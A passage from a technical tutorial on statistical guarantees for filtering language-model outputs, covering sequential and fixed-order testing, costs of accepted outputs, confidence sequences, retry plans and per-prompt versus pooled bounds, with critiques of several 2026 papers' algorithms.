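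Syed and Yasaei ran into the same difficulty. Their smallest threshold silenced no alarms, so it provided no data for a bound, and testing upwards from there stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. For a check, it is natural to start at the largest K and work down, because a short check has a high false-pass probability whatever the proposals are like.

Fixed-sequence testing gives less information than the grid. It shows that the certified settings meet one target chosen in advance, but the values of L in the fifth column don't all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. For K = 44, the developer can claim that A is at least 3.4%, the value the test required, but not that it is at least 3.9%. The developer can choose any of the certified settings for any reason, including cost.

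A developer comparing values of both K and τ can start several walks. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow this if the developer fixes the starting points in advance and splits the error probability equally among them. With three thresholds, the developer would run one walk for each threshold, starting at the largest K and moving down, with each test at level β/3.

Testing candidates in a fixed order has the greatest advantage over a corrected grid when the evidence is barely sufficient. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), dividing the error across all candidates certified a policy in none of 300 resampled calibration sets for question answering. A fixed order based on separate problems certified a policy in 23 sets, and one based on a different benchmark did so in 22. Both rates are under 8%, and no order succeeded with a stricter target of 0.5%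 errors, so a good order doesn't remove the need for a larger sample.

### A theorem that doesn't cover its algorithm

Dong and Shinnou (2026) make a related mistake in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their mistake concerns CIC, a method that lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is below a threshold set on labelled examples. As with K, the developer wants to use the data to pick a setting and then quote a bound as though the setting had been fixed in advance.

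Their theorem is correct. The method uses a grid of thresholds fixed before anyone sees the labelled results. For each threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, with the confidence error divided by the number of thresholds. It then chooses the highest threshold whose bound is within the target. This is the grid procedure above, with an upper bound on errors instead of a lower bound on acceptances.

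The printed algorithm instead tries every uncertainty score in the labelled data as a threshold and calculates each bound at the full confidence error. It stores a threshold whenever its bound meets the target, and continues to the end of the list even after failures. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the grid of thresholds should strictly be fixed in advance. They justify using the full error by describing the procedure as fixed-sequence testing, but that method is valid only because it stops at the first failure.

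Adding the missing stop wouldn't be enough. The scan starts with only the most confident answer, and even if that answer is correct, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 0.95. That is above any useful target, so the procedure would stop there without certifying a threshold.

An exact calculation shows how much the scan can understate the risk. Suppose the uncertainty scores are unrelated to correctness, the true error rate is just above 25% at every threshold, and the target is 25%. Any threshold that the algorithm returns is then a mistake, which should happen at most 5% of the time. The algorithm makes one whenever any of these happens:

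- the 11 most confident answers contain no errors,
- the first 18 contain at most one,
- the first 23 contain at most two, and so on.

With only 50 labelled examples, the probability of at least one of these events is 12.9%, and it rises with more examples because there are more opportunities. This is hard to see in the paper's experiments because the tables give the average error rate over 100 random splits, not the share of splits in which the true error rate exceeded the target.

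Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in an earlier method, LEC, which also scans every observed score. LEC requires the observed errors to be sufficiently below the target, rather than using a confidence bound, and its claimed guarantee is only that the error rate is controlled on average over calibration sets. Their counterexample has 25 labelled examples and a 20% target. Uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers are wrong when the score is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6. They summed over all 3,276 ways the examples can fall into the four bands and got an error rate among accepted answers of 20.8%, which is only slightly above the target but disproves the guarantee.

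#### Valid ways to use observed scores

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that thresholds taken from the data are valid if the developer decides in advance which ranks to test, such as the 50th, 100th and 150th most confident answers, and divides the allowed error among them. The developer must also leave the answer that sets each threshold out of that threshold's error count. *I-CALM* (2026) still tests thresholds in order, but it starts from several preset points, divides the allowed error among those starts and stops each sequence of tests at its first failure. This is close to what CIC's algorithm was meant to do.

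*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* accepts a threshold only if every more cautious one also satisfies the requirement. This removes isolated thresholds that pass by chance. But the paper claims control only in the limit of a large calibration set, so it gives no guarantee for any particular sample size.

The plain grid also performs well against newer methods. Across 60 combinations of model, dataset and target, Wang and colleagues compared their correction for LEC with a grid of 20 preset thresholds that had the error divided among them. The grid let the model answer more questions in 51 combinations and fewer in six. The grid's guarantee covers the particular threshold that the developer will use, whereas the correction's guarantee is partly an average over calibration sets. The grid's guarantee is therefore more useful to someone about to deploy one threshold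 or one value of K.

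## Stopping early and counting the cost

Once the developer has settled on K, every proposal costs K trials, including the proposals that fail.

### The cost of one accepted output

Let g be the cost of generating a proposal and c the cost of one trial. Each proposal costs g + Kc whether or not it passes, and it takes 1/A proposals on average to get one acceptance. The average cost of an accepted output is therefore

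(g + Kc) / A.

In the earlier worked example, a pilot gave L = 0.2135 and the Hoeffding formula gave K = 57. Suppose the true acceptance rate is 0.25 and a trial costs a fifth as much as a generation. If we count one generation as one unit, an accepted output costs

(1 + 57 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 12.4 / 0.25 = 49.6 units.

Trials account for 45.6 of these units. The developer doesn't know A, but can divide by L instead to get a cautious budget of 58.1 units, which is at least the true average whenever L is a correct lower bound. Exact binomial probabilities reduced K from 57 to 29 in that example. If A stayed at 0.25, the smaller K would reduce the average to 27.2 units.

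A pilot of 200 proposals costs 200 × 12.4 = 2,480 units, as much as 50 accepted outputs. If the developer goes on to use the same check, they can keep the pilot's roughly 50 accepted outputs, because these come from the same distribution as later ones. A pilot run only to choose K is an extra cost, because its outputs passed a different check from later ones.

The cost formula also helps in choosing between checks that are equally strict with bad proposals. The table shows what an accepted output would cost under four checks from the section on computing K if every proposal had q = 0.8. Each of these checks passes a proposal with q = 0.6 about 1% of the time or less.

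| Successes required | Cost if a trial costs 1/5 of a generation | Cost if a trial costs 1/100 of a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 20.9 | 8.1 |
| 24 of 29 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| 42 of 55 | at most 15.0 | at most 1.9 |
| 52 of 70 | at most 16.7 | at most 1.9 |

The shortest check has the highest figure in both columns because it rejects 87% of these good proposals. If only one proposal in ten is good, all the figures are about ten times higher, but the checks rank in the same order.

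### Capping the number of attempts

A system that keeps generating until something passes may run for a very long time on a hard prompt. With independent attempts, the probability that T in a row all fail is (1 − A)^T. If L is at or below A, this is at most

(1 − L)^T.

To keep the probability that a run ends with no accepted output below m, the developer needs a cap of T ≥ ln(m)/ln(1 − L) attempts. With L = 0.2135 and m = 1%, the cap is 20 attempts, which use at most 248 units. If the true acceptance rate A is 0.25, 0.3% of runs with this cap end with no accepted output. If the pilot had five acceptances in 200, L would be 0.0099, and the developer would need a cap of 463 attempts for the same 1%.

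The cap doesn't weaken the limit δ/A on bad outputs, because an output that passes on the fifteenth attempt has the same distribution as one that passes on the first. It also doesn't change the average number of attempts per accepted output. Both results hold only if every attempt is a fresh proposal. When a model rewrites its failed drafts, as in the experiments by Lingam and colleagues, the developer needs the correction for multiple drafts given earlier.

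Runs that hit the cap can also show that the model or the check no longer behaves as it did in the pilot. If at most one run in a hundred should end without an accepted output and three in a row do, such a change is the most likely explanation.

#### What to return at the cap

When the system reaches the cap, it should state explicitly that no output passed. For training data, that means leaving the prompt out and recording it. Returning the failed proposal with the best score is unsafe because that score may be high by luck. Among 20 proposals that all have q = 0.6, the best typically succeeds in about 41 of its 57 trials, a share of 0.72, which looks close to the threshold of 0.8.

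*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) builds abstention into the sampling distribution. Its method samples from a language model's outputs on the condition that a score exceeds a threshold. For some prompts, the model may produce almost nothing that qualifies, and the conditional distribution is then hard to estimate or doesn't exist. The method therefore mixes in, with a small fixed probability, an abstention response that always passes the threshold.

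Sampling from this mixture by trial and error amounts to giving up with a fixed probability before each attempt. If that probability is 1%, the system abstains on about 4% of requests when the acceptance rate A is 0.25 and on 91% when A is 0.001. Emmenegger and colleagues count an abstention as factually correct, so a system that always abstained would have an error rate of zero. Anyone reporting such a system's error rate should also report how often it abstains.

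### Searching for the cheapest check

Watts and Sokol use the cost formula to choose a check. They call their voting method Repeated Checking with Regeneration, and write n for the number of voters and k for the number of approvals required.

Their formulas need a sample of answers whose correctness is known. Let b be the share of answers that are bad, and let a_b and a_g be the average approval rates of bad and good answers. If the votes are independent, a bad answer passes with probability P_b = P(Binomial(n, a_b) ≥ k), and a good one with probability P_g, which uses a_g instead. The acceptance rate is

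A = b P_b + (1 − b) P_g,

the share of accepted answers that are bad is b P_b / A, and the cost of an accepted answer is (1 + n c)/A, where c is the cost of a vote relative to an answer. The failure formula is Bayes' rule again. Unlike δ/A, it estimates how many accepted answers are actually wrong, and for that it needs labelled answers.

A computer tries many pairs of n and k and discards any pair if another needs less computation and is more reliable. From the remaining pairs that meet the target failure rate, the developer then picks the one that needs the least computation.

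#### Two ways to estimate the failure rate

Averaging the approval rates can badly underestimate how many bad answers pass. Suppose bad answers have an average approval rate of 20%, and the check requires nine approvals from twelve voters. If every bad answer has a rate of 20%, about 0.006% of them pass. If four fifths have a rate of 5% and one fifth have a rate of 80%, the average is still 20%, but 16% of bad answers pass, almost all of them from the fifth that voters find convincing.

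The second estimator from Watts and Sokol uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer to calculate that answer's chance of passing, then adds up the results. It is safer because convincing bad answers keep their high rates. It also needs more data, because estimating each rate takes many votes. Watts and Sokol used 50 votes per answer.

They compared both estimators with the results of the two experiments described earlier, the maths problem and the passcode.

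| | Maths problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers (bad ones) | 100 (62) | 50 (11) |
| Average approval rate, bad answers | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Average approval rate, good answers | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Cost of a vote relative to an answer | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Predicted failures, average rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted failures, one rate per answer | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Observed failures (95% interval) | 15.6% (13.4–17.8%) | 3.2% (2.3–4.5%) |

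The estimator with one rate per answer gives estimates inside the interval for both the maths problem and the passcode. The simpler estimator is almost exact on the maths problem but slightly too optimistic on the passcode. An approved answer to the maths problem cost 6.61 times as much as a single unchecked answer, compared with predictions of 6.42 and 6.48.

Like the acceptance rate earlier, the predictions suggest that the tests required three approvals out of six, not the stated four. With four, the formula for average rates gives 3.7% failures on the maths problem, not 15.5%. The likely cause is a change of definition. In the 2024 version of the paper, Watts and Sokol counted disapprovals and rejected an answer that received four, which is the same as requiring three approvals.

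#### Why neither estimate is a bound

Both estimators insert sample averages into a formula without allowing for sampling error. The passcode estimates come from only 11 bad answers. If a tenth of all bad answers were especially convincing, a sample of 11 would contain none of those 31% of the time.

This matters most for extrapolations. In both tasks, the estimated failure rate falls by a constant factor with each fixed increase in cost. Watts and Sokol extend this trend to estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion on the passcode task would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked answer using the simpler estimator, or 160 times as much using the other. But suppose one answer in a thousand leaks the passcode in a way that every voter approves. A sample of 50 answers would include no such leak about 95% of the time, and the failure rate would stay near 0.1% however many voters were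 used.

Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially as compute increases if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is huge. Their estimates are useful for choosing n and k, but a guarantee requires separate evidence.

### Stopping when the verdict is settled

A check with K = 57 and τ = 0.8 requires 46 successes, so it allows 11 failures. The developer can stop at the twelfth failure or the forty-sixth success, because the verdict is then the same as it would be after all 57 trials. The same proposals pass, so A, L and δ don't change.

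Most of the trials saved are on rejected proposals. A proposal is rejected at its twelfth failure, which happens after 30 trials on average if q = 0.6 and after 15 if q = 0.2. A proposal with q = 0.9 needs about 51 trials to reach the 46 successes required for acceptance. If a quarter of proposals have q = 0.9 and the rest have q = 0.6, the average falls from 57 trials to about 35, and the work per accepted output falls from about 50 units to 32.

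Watts and Sokol also suggest stopping a vote once its verdict is settled. Given their average approval rates on the maths problem, this would take about 4.5 votes on average instead of six, and would reduce the cost of an approved answer from about 6.5 to 5.4.

Running trials one after another takes longer than running them all at once. In the 57-trial check, the earliest possible verdict comes at the twelfth trial, so the developer can run the first twelve together without wasting any.

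Early stopping makes the recorded share of successes a biased estimate of q, because testing of a rejected proposal always ends at exactly 12 failures. A developer can instead estimate the average q of all proposals from just the first twelve trials of each, which always take place. A pilot that compares several values of K still needs the full number of trials on every proposal.

### Stopping on a running estimate

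Accepting a proposal as soon as its running share of successes reaches the threshold is a mistake. Suppose the developer checks the share after every trial from the fifth onwards and accepts if it is at least 0.8. A proposal with q = 0.6 then passes about 38% of the time, mostly because four successes in the first five trials are enough, and it achieves that about a third of the time. If the developer instead runs all 57 trials and checks only at the end, the same proposal passes 0.07% of the time.

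Simulations in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) show a milder form of the problem. The paper studies when to activate changes that an AI proposes to a formal specification. In one setting, the true success rate was 89% and activating the change was a mistake. Repeating a test designed for a single look as results arrived led to wrong activation in 56 of 1,000 runs, after a median of 107 results. An exact test that divided its error probability among the looks made no mistakes in 1,000 runs.

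#### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that lets the user check the results after every trial. It compares two hypotheses, such as q = 0.6 (bad) and q = 0.8 (good), by tracking the ratio of the results' probability under the good hypothesis to their probability under the bad one. The ratio starts at 1. A success is 0.8/0.6 times as likely under the good hypothesis, so it multiplies the ratio by 4/3. A failure is 0.2/0.4 times as likely, so it halves the ratio. The developer accepts the proposal if the ratio reaches 100 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 0.1.

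If q is 0.6, the average multiplier is

0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1,

so the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 can reach 100 with probability at most 1%. This limit covers the whole series of looks, not just one of them. For a lower q, the average multiplier is below 1 and the limit still holds. The same argument with the ratio turned upside down shows that the test rejects a proposal with q = 0.8 at most 10% of the time.

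The check that requires 52 successes in 70 has the same two error limits. The next table compares the average number of trials.

| True q | All 70 trials | Stop when settled | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70 | 47 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 65 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 58 | 24 |

The last column uses Wald's approximation, which ignores the small overshoot past the limit when the test stops, so the real averages are slightly higher. The test takes longest when q is about 0.7, averaging roughly 53 trials. Single runs can last much longer, so the developer should set a maximum number of trials and reject any proposal still undecided at that point. These extra rejections can't increase the number of bad proposals that pass.

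Stopping once the verdict is settled doesn't change the check, but Wald's test is a new check with its own acceptance rate. A developer who uses Wald's test must also run the pilot with it and use 1% in place of δ.

#### Confidence sequences

A pilot that stops as soon as L is high enough has the same problem, and a Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow for it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe bounds that hold at every sample size at once. If L_n is the lower bound after n proposals, the requirement is

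P(L_n ≤ A for every n) ≥ 1 − β.

The developer can then stop at any time and for any reason, or continue after planning to stop, but the intervals are wider. Howard and colleagues report that these intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

For data with two outcomes, there is a simple version that extends Wald's ratio. Instead of comparing a candidate value p with a single alternative, it compares p with the average of all alternatives between 0 and 1. That average gives any count of successes in n trials the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The ratio is therefore 1/[(n + 1) × b(n, p, x)], where b(n, p, x) is the binomial probability of x successes in n trials. If p is the true value, the ratio has an expected value of 1 and reaches 1/β with probability at most β. After each trial, the developer keeps every p for which

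(n + 1) × b(n, p, x) > β,

and L_n is the lowest value in the range that remains.

*A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016) uses this rule to decide when a simulation has run long enough to show whether a p-value is above or below a cutoff. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) credits the underlying results to Robbins in 1970 and Lai in 1976. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* instead sets a schedule for how much of the error probability the test may have used by each step, and calculates the stopping limits from that schedule.

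For 60 acceptances in 200 proposals and β = 0.05, the rule gives L = 0.201, compared with 0.247 from Clopper–Pearson. In the Hoeffding formula for K, the lower value adds only three trials. The developer may also be able to stop sooner. In the earlier example, the 24-out-of-29 check meets its 5% target if L is at least 0.16. If 30% of proposals pass, the running bound reaches that level after about 85 proposals.

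### Chance-constrained inference

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies a confidence sequence to individual questions. The method draws answers to one question one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, it calculates the observed share of invalid ones and a radius

r_n = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/β) / (2n) ).

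If the share plus the radius is at or below a chosen limit, the method declares the question feasible and returns the next answer the model generates. If the share minus the radius is above the limit, it declares the question infeasible and returns nothing. It also returns nothing if it reaches a maximum number of samples without meeting either condition.

Unlike the checks discussed so far, this method certifies the proposal distribution for a question rather than a particular proposal. The verifier does not check the answer the user receives. The method needs little computation to identify feasible questions when the limit is loose, and it can stop early on infeasible ones.

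Mohandas tested the method on factual questions with Llama 3.3 70B, using a limit of 40% invalid answers, β = 0.05 and at most 40 samples. The method classified all the easy questions as feasible after an average of 9.3 samples. It classified all the hard ones, such as questions about future events, as infeasible after an average of 6.1. The medium questions took an average of 14.7 samples, and it classified half of them as feasible.

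#### The reported averages don't fit the formula

Even if every answer is valid, the method can't declare a question feasible until the radius is 0.4 or less. The radius is 0.407 at 16 samples and 0.395 at 17, so every feasible question needs at least 17 samples, and an average of 9.3 is impossible. If every answer is invalid, the radius must be below 0.6, which first happens at seven samples, but the reported average for hard questions is 6.1.

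The experiments therefore cannot have used the formula as printed. The code may have used a base-10 logarithm, which would reduce the minimum to seven samples for feasible questions and three for infeasible ones, but would also make the radius too small for the stated confidence.

Mohandas also says that the method "by construction" returns no invalid answers. A limit of 40% doesn't guarantee that, so the observed rate of zero would have to come from the questions themselves or from a small sample.

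#### Why the radius can't hold for every sample size

The proof relies on a technique that Howard and colleagues call stitching. It divides the samples into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and gives each stretch a share of the error probability. The shares must add up to at most β. The formula's log₂(2n) term corresponds to shares of β, β/2, β/3, β/4 and so on. The first four already total 2.08β, and the sum grows without limit. Howard and colleagues instead divide by the stretch number raised to a power greater than 1, which keeps the sum finite.

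The claim can't be proved another way. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running average keeps straying from its expected value. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that this law limits how quickly any confidence sequence can shrink. When half the answers are invalid, the printed radius shrinks at exactly the limiting rate, with only a constant added inside the root. A sharper form of the law, proved in the 1940s, implies that the running share will eventually leave such an interval with probability 1.

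The flaw is harmless in runs as short as those in the experiments. With at most 40 samples, the printed rule has at most about a 0.12% chance of declaring a question feasible when 40% of its answers are invalid, far below the stated 5%. But the claim that the developer can sample for as long as desired does not hold.

#### A valid replacement

Howard and colleagues give a stitched radius that does hold for every sample size. For data with two outcomes, it is

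0.85 × √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/β)) / n ).

The binomial rule from the previous subsection is also valid, and it reaches a decision much sooner. Let x be the number of invalid answers and p the limit. The developer stops when (n + 1) × b(n, p, x) is at most β, and declares the question feasible if x/n is below p and infeasible if it is above. The table gives the fewest samples that can decide a question when p = 0.4 and β = 0.05.

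| Rule | Feasible, if all answers are valid | Infeasible, if all answers are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Radius printed by Mohandas | 17 | 7 |
| Stitched radius | 24 | 10 |
| Binomial rule | 11 | 6 |

The stitched radius is slow here partly because it is designed to shrink as fast as possible in very long runs. According to *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), bounds of this type tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. The binomial rule also accounts for the fact that a share near 0 or 1 varies less than one near one half, which matters more as the limit gets stricter. For a limit of 5% invalid answers, the binomial rule needs 158 valid answers in a row, while the printed radius needs 1,222.

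Wald's test can be even faster if the developer knows roughly what share of answers will be invalid. Suppose easy questions usually produce about 10% invalid answers. Testing an invalid rate of 0.4 against 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.5 for each valid answer and by 0.25 for each invalid one. The ratio passes 20, which is 1/β, after eight valid answers in a row.

With any of these valid rules, β limits the probability of error on each question, not the share of errors among the questions declared feasible. Suppose 90% of questions are infeasible and the rule wrongly declares 5% of those feasible. Out of 100 questions, it then declares feasible 4.5 infeasible ones and at most 10 feasible ones, so at least 31% of the questions it declares feasible are infeasible. To limit that share, the developer must again divide the error probability by the acceptance rate, which here is the share of questions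 the rule declares feasible.

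## One guarantee for the whole dataset or one for each prompt

The guarantee δ/A and the pilot it relies on both apply to a single prompt s, whose acceptance rate Lingam and colleagues write as A_s. Their coding experiments used 800 training problems, so following the rule literally would require 800 pilots. A developer can instead run one pilot across the whole dataset, which guarantees only the average. This takes far less computation, but the guarantee can fail badly if the developer then retries the hard prompts.

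### A certificate for every prompt

To make 1,000 lower bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the developer gives each prompt an equal share of β, which is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. With 20 pilot proposals per prompt, Hoeffding's inequality then subtracts

√(ln(20,000) / 40) = 0.498

from the observed share. A prompt with fewer than ten acceptances gets no certificate, and one with exactly ten gets L = 0.002. If A_s is 0.3, ten or more acceptances happen only about 5% of the time.

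Clopper–Pearson helps little with pilots this small. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the developer wants at most 5% bad proposals, so L must be at least 0.2. Hoeffding requires 14 acceptances out of 20, and Clopper–Pearson requires 13.

Guaranteeing each prompt separately takes many more proposals, mainly because each prompt needs its own pilot and less because β is split. Even with the full β for every prompt, Hoeffding would still subtract 0.27, and on average up to 50 of the 1,000 bounds could be too high. For L to be at least half the observed share, a prompt needs about 40 acceptances with the split β, compared with nine for a single prompt at β = 0.05. If A_s is 0.05, getting 40 acceptances takes about 800 proposals per prompt, or 800,000 for the dataset.

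### A guarantee for the average

For a pooled guarantee, each pilot draw picks a prompt at random and then one proposal for it. A bad proposal still passes with probability at most δ, whichever prompt it answers, so Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | pass) ≤ δ / (average of A_s over prompts).

With 20,000 such draws, the same budget as before, Hoeffding subtracts only 0.009.

If the dataset is larger than the pilot, the draws should cover as many prompts as possible, because part of the variance comes from differences between prompts and more samples per prompt can't reduce it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) derives this for a different quantity, also averaged over prompts and repeated samples. Suppose half of all prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.9 and half have 0.01. One proposal from each of 1,000 prompts estimates the average with a typical error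 of 0.016, while 20 proposals from each of 50 prompts give one of 0.063.

The pooled guarantee covers a randomly chosen accepted output, and most accepted outputs come from easy prompts. In the half-and-half dataset, one attempt at each of 1,000 prompts yields about 450 accepted outputs from easy prompts and five from hard ones, so the average barely reflects the hard ones. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found a similar problem in benchmark scores. On three benchmarks, including GAIA, which tests AI agents, at least one prompt almost never passed. In a single run on GAIA, the agent appeared to pass 17 of 27 web-search questions, but based on repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was only six.

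The pooled guarantee also doesn't fit the theorem that Lingam and colleagues use to compare a guided weak model with a strong one. That theorem averages the success probability of hints over the tasks the system will face, so a hard task counts as much as an equally common easy one. The pooled guarantee instead weights each task by its acceptance rate.

### Retrying until something passes

Developers often want an accepted output for every prompt, so they retry the prompts that fail. Each prompt then supplies one output, and the limit on the bad share becomes the average of δ/A_s over prompts. In the half-and-half dataset with δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.1% for the easy prompts and 100% for the hard ones, which averages to 51%. With one attempt per prompt, the limit was 0.01/0.455, or 2.2%. The limit with retries is never smaller than the limit with one attempt, which is δ divided by the average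 acceptance rate, and it can be far larger.

Retrying can actually increase the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Suppose half the prompts are hard and half are easy. Every proposal for a hard prompt is bad but has a 1% chance of passing the check, while every proposal for an easy prompt is good and passes. After one attempt per prompt, about 1% of accepted outputs are bad. After retrying until every prompt has an accepted output, half are bad.

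One formula covers every plan. Each attempt produces a bad accepted output with probability at most δ, so the expected number of bad outputs is at most δ times the expected number of attempts. Dividing by the expected number of accepted outputs gives

limit on the bad share = δ × (expected attempts / expected accepted outputs).

The next table applies it to the half-and-half dataset.

| Sampling plan | Accepted outputs from hard prompts | Limit on the bad share |
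|---|---|---|
| One attempt per prompt | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Up to 5 attempts | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Up to 20 attempts | 15% | 16% |
| Up to 100 attempts | 39% | 39% |
| Retry until one passes | 50% | 51% |
| Collect more outputs for harder prompts | 91% | 91% |

The last row collects outputs in proportion to each prompt's rejection rate.

The pilot should therefore follow the sampling plan that the developer will use. The developer draws prompts at random, runs the full plan on each, and records the number of attempts and whether an output passed. The developer then computes an upper bound on the average number of attempts and a lower bound on the share of prompts with an accepted output, each with confidence error β/2. With 1,000 prompts, up to 20 attempts each, and results that match the expected values, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 19% on the bad share, close to the 16% in the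 table.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a capped plan. It generates responses to each prompt until one passes a filter, and drops the prompt after five failures. The paper reports the average number of responses needed and the number of prompts dropped, which are enough to calculate the number of attempts per accepted output.

The average q of all proposals remains a floor for accepted ones even with unlimited retries, because it holds for each prompt separately.

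#### How uneven real prompts are

Real acceptance rates take more than two values. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by Pythia models, a family of older open models, at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, the chance that all k attempts fail decreases exponentially with k. The average of this chance over the problems decreases more slowly, like k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the density of success rates p is approximately proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A few very hard problems then dominate the average after many attempts.

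How much retries weaken the guarantee depends on the same tail. If b is 1 or less, the average of 1/A_s and the expected number of attempts are both infinite, but the limit on the bad share stays finite because no single prompt's bad share can exceed 100%. If acceptance rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (b = 1) and δ is 0.01, the limit is 2% with one attempt per prompt and 5.6% with unlimited retries. With a density proportional to p^(−0.7) over the same range (b = 0.3), the limits are 4.3% and 35%.

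There are still good reasons to retry. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset built by sampling the same number of answers for every problem and keeping the correct ones. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the kept answers, and 51.1% of these problems had no kept answers. Tong and colleagues instead sampled until each problem had either 40 correct answers or, in a second plan, a number of correct answers proportional to its failure rate, up to 192. Both plans capped attempts. Models trained on the resulting datasets outperformed models trained on a dataset of about the same size built with equal attempts. These plans correspond to the last two rows of the table, so a developer who adopts one with a fallible check needs a much smaller δ.

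### Groups of similar prompts

A developer can also choose a middle option between one pilot per prompt and one for the whole dataset, by sorting the prompts into G groups, running a pilot for each group, and giving each a confidence error of β/G. The pooled argument then applies within each group. The table shows how much the Hoeffding bound subtracts from the measured acceptance rate when 20,000 pilot proposals are divided equally among the groups.

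| Number of groups | Proposals per group | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one prompt each) | 20 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.036 |
| 1 (pooled) | 20,000 | 0.009 |

Ten groups seem a good compromise here. If the prompts in a group have similar acceptance rates, retrying also does little damage, because the average of 1/A_s is then close to 1 divided by the average of A_s. The developer can use more trials in a hard group or leave the group out.

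The groups must not depend on the pilot results used to certify them. They can be based on topic labels or on difficulty predicted from separate data. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) groups queries by predicted difficulty when searching for worked examples to include in a prompt, and sets a separate attempt limit for each group. Easier groups usually needed one or two attempts. In the hardest group, with a Llama model on the sentiment dataset SST-5, successful searches took 4.8 attempts on average, and 14.3% of queries used up their limit.

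#### What experiments with groups have measured

Most of the evidence comes from systems that set a threshold on a model's uncertainty. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, send easy questions to a fast model and the rest to a slower one that reasons at length. They limit how often this makes the result worse. A single threshold kept the average within its target but let some groups exceed it in seven of nine comparisons. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, with a target of 8%, the excess was 10.3 percentage points. Separate thresholds removed the excess in all nine but reduced the computation saved in six. On ZebraLogic, the saving fell from 27.7% to 10.9% of tokens.

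Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible unless the slow model handles almost all of them. That result doesn't rule out a certificate for every prompt in a training set, because a developer can draw more proposals for the same prompt. The guarantee Huang and colleagues give holds for each group separately, so with ten independent groups at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one guarantee fails can reach 40%. They also use a normal approximation, so the 95% confidence level is approximate.

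In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the mix of questions. They set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers given. When hard questions then made up half the test, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced both figures to zero.

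Their full method divides the confidence error among all the groups and lets a question fall back to a broader group. When the mix didn't change, the method had no violations in 500 trials for these two models, but Qwen answered 48% of questions instead of 85%, and Llama answered 48% instead of 70%. Dividing the error accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points Qwen lost.

Most of the improvement seems to come from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tuned a single threshold so that the model answered the same share of questions as it did with their method, and the single threshold protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. A developer wouldn't know that share in advance, so the groups are still useful for finding it.

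Even with an unchanged mix, the single threshold exceeded the error target in 11% of trials for Qwen, more than the 5% the method allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a valid confidence bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that the method picks the highest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for that choice, the same mistake as in CIC's printed algorithm. Chance variation in the test sets also adds violations. Their full method divides the error among groups but not among thresholds, so its formal guarantee also fails to account for the choice of threshold.

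Small groups are hard to certify. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 10%, a group needs 29 examples with no errors, or 44 if the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion is split equally among five groups. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) reports more consistent benefits from group information. In generated biographies, methods that used this information brought each group closer to its target coverage for both models and every scoring method tested.

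### Dropping the hard prompts

Removing prompts that rarely pass can invalidate the bounds. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have acceptance rates just below the required level, and the developer calculates each L at the full β of 0.05. Up to about 50 prompts will have an L above that level by chance, and if the developer keeps only those, every certificate will be false.

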